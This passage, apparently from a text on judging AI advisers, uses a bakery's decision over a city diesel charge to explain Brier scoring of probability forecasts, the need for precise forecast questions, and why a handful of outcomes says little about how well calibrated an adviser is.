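In three years, the bakery will know whether the city introduced the charge. The adviser can state a probability now, and the actor can record it for scoring later. A common measure is the Brier score,

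(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the adviser believes that the charge has a 30% chance, these are its possible scores:

| Reported probability | Score if the charge comes | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
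| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Under the Brier score, an adviser gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. Unlike with a penalty for wrong answers, it also gets credit for useful probabilities below a threshold for answering, so it doesn't have to choose between a firm prediction and "I don't know".

The forecast needs a precise question, such as whether a charge for diesel vans will be in force in the city centre by 1 October 2029. A vaguer prediction, such as "the city will crack down on diesel", leaves room for argument about whether it happened. The actor could also ask for forecasts of earlier events, such as whether the council will open a consultation by next spring, to start building a record sooner.

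A single outcome is weak evidence of how accurate the adviser is. If the adviser gives a 30% chance and the charge comes, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Even 20 forecasts at 30% leave a lot of doubt. If they are accurate and the events are independent, anywhere from 2 to 10 of the events could plausibly happen, and the actor should also expect 10 if the true chance were 50%. The bakery's decision changes at 32.5%, so 20 forecasts could not show whether the real probability is above or below that threshold.

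By the time enough outcomes are known, the developer may have replaced the adviser with a model that has no record. Some outcomes are never known. If the bakery leases the electric van, it will learn how much trouble the change caused, but not what would have gone wrong with the diesel van.
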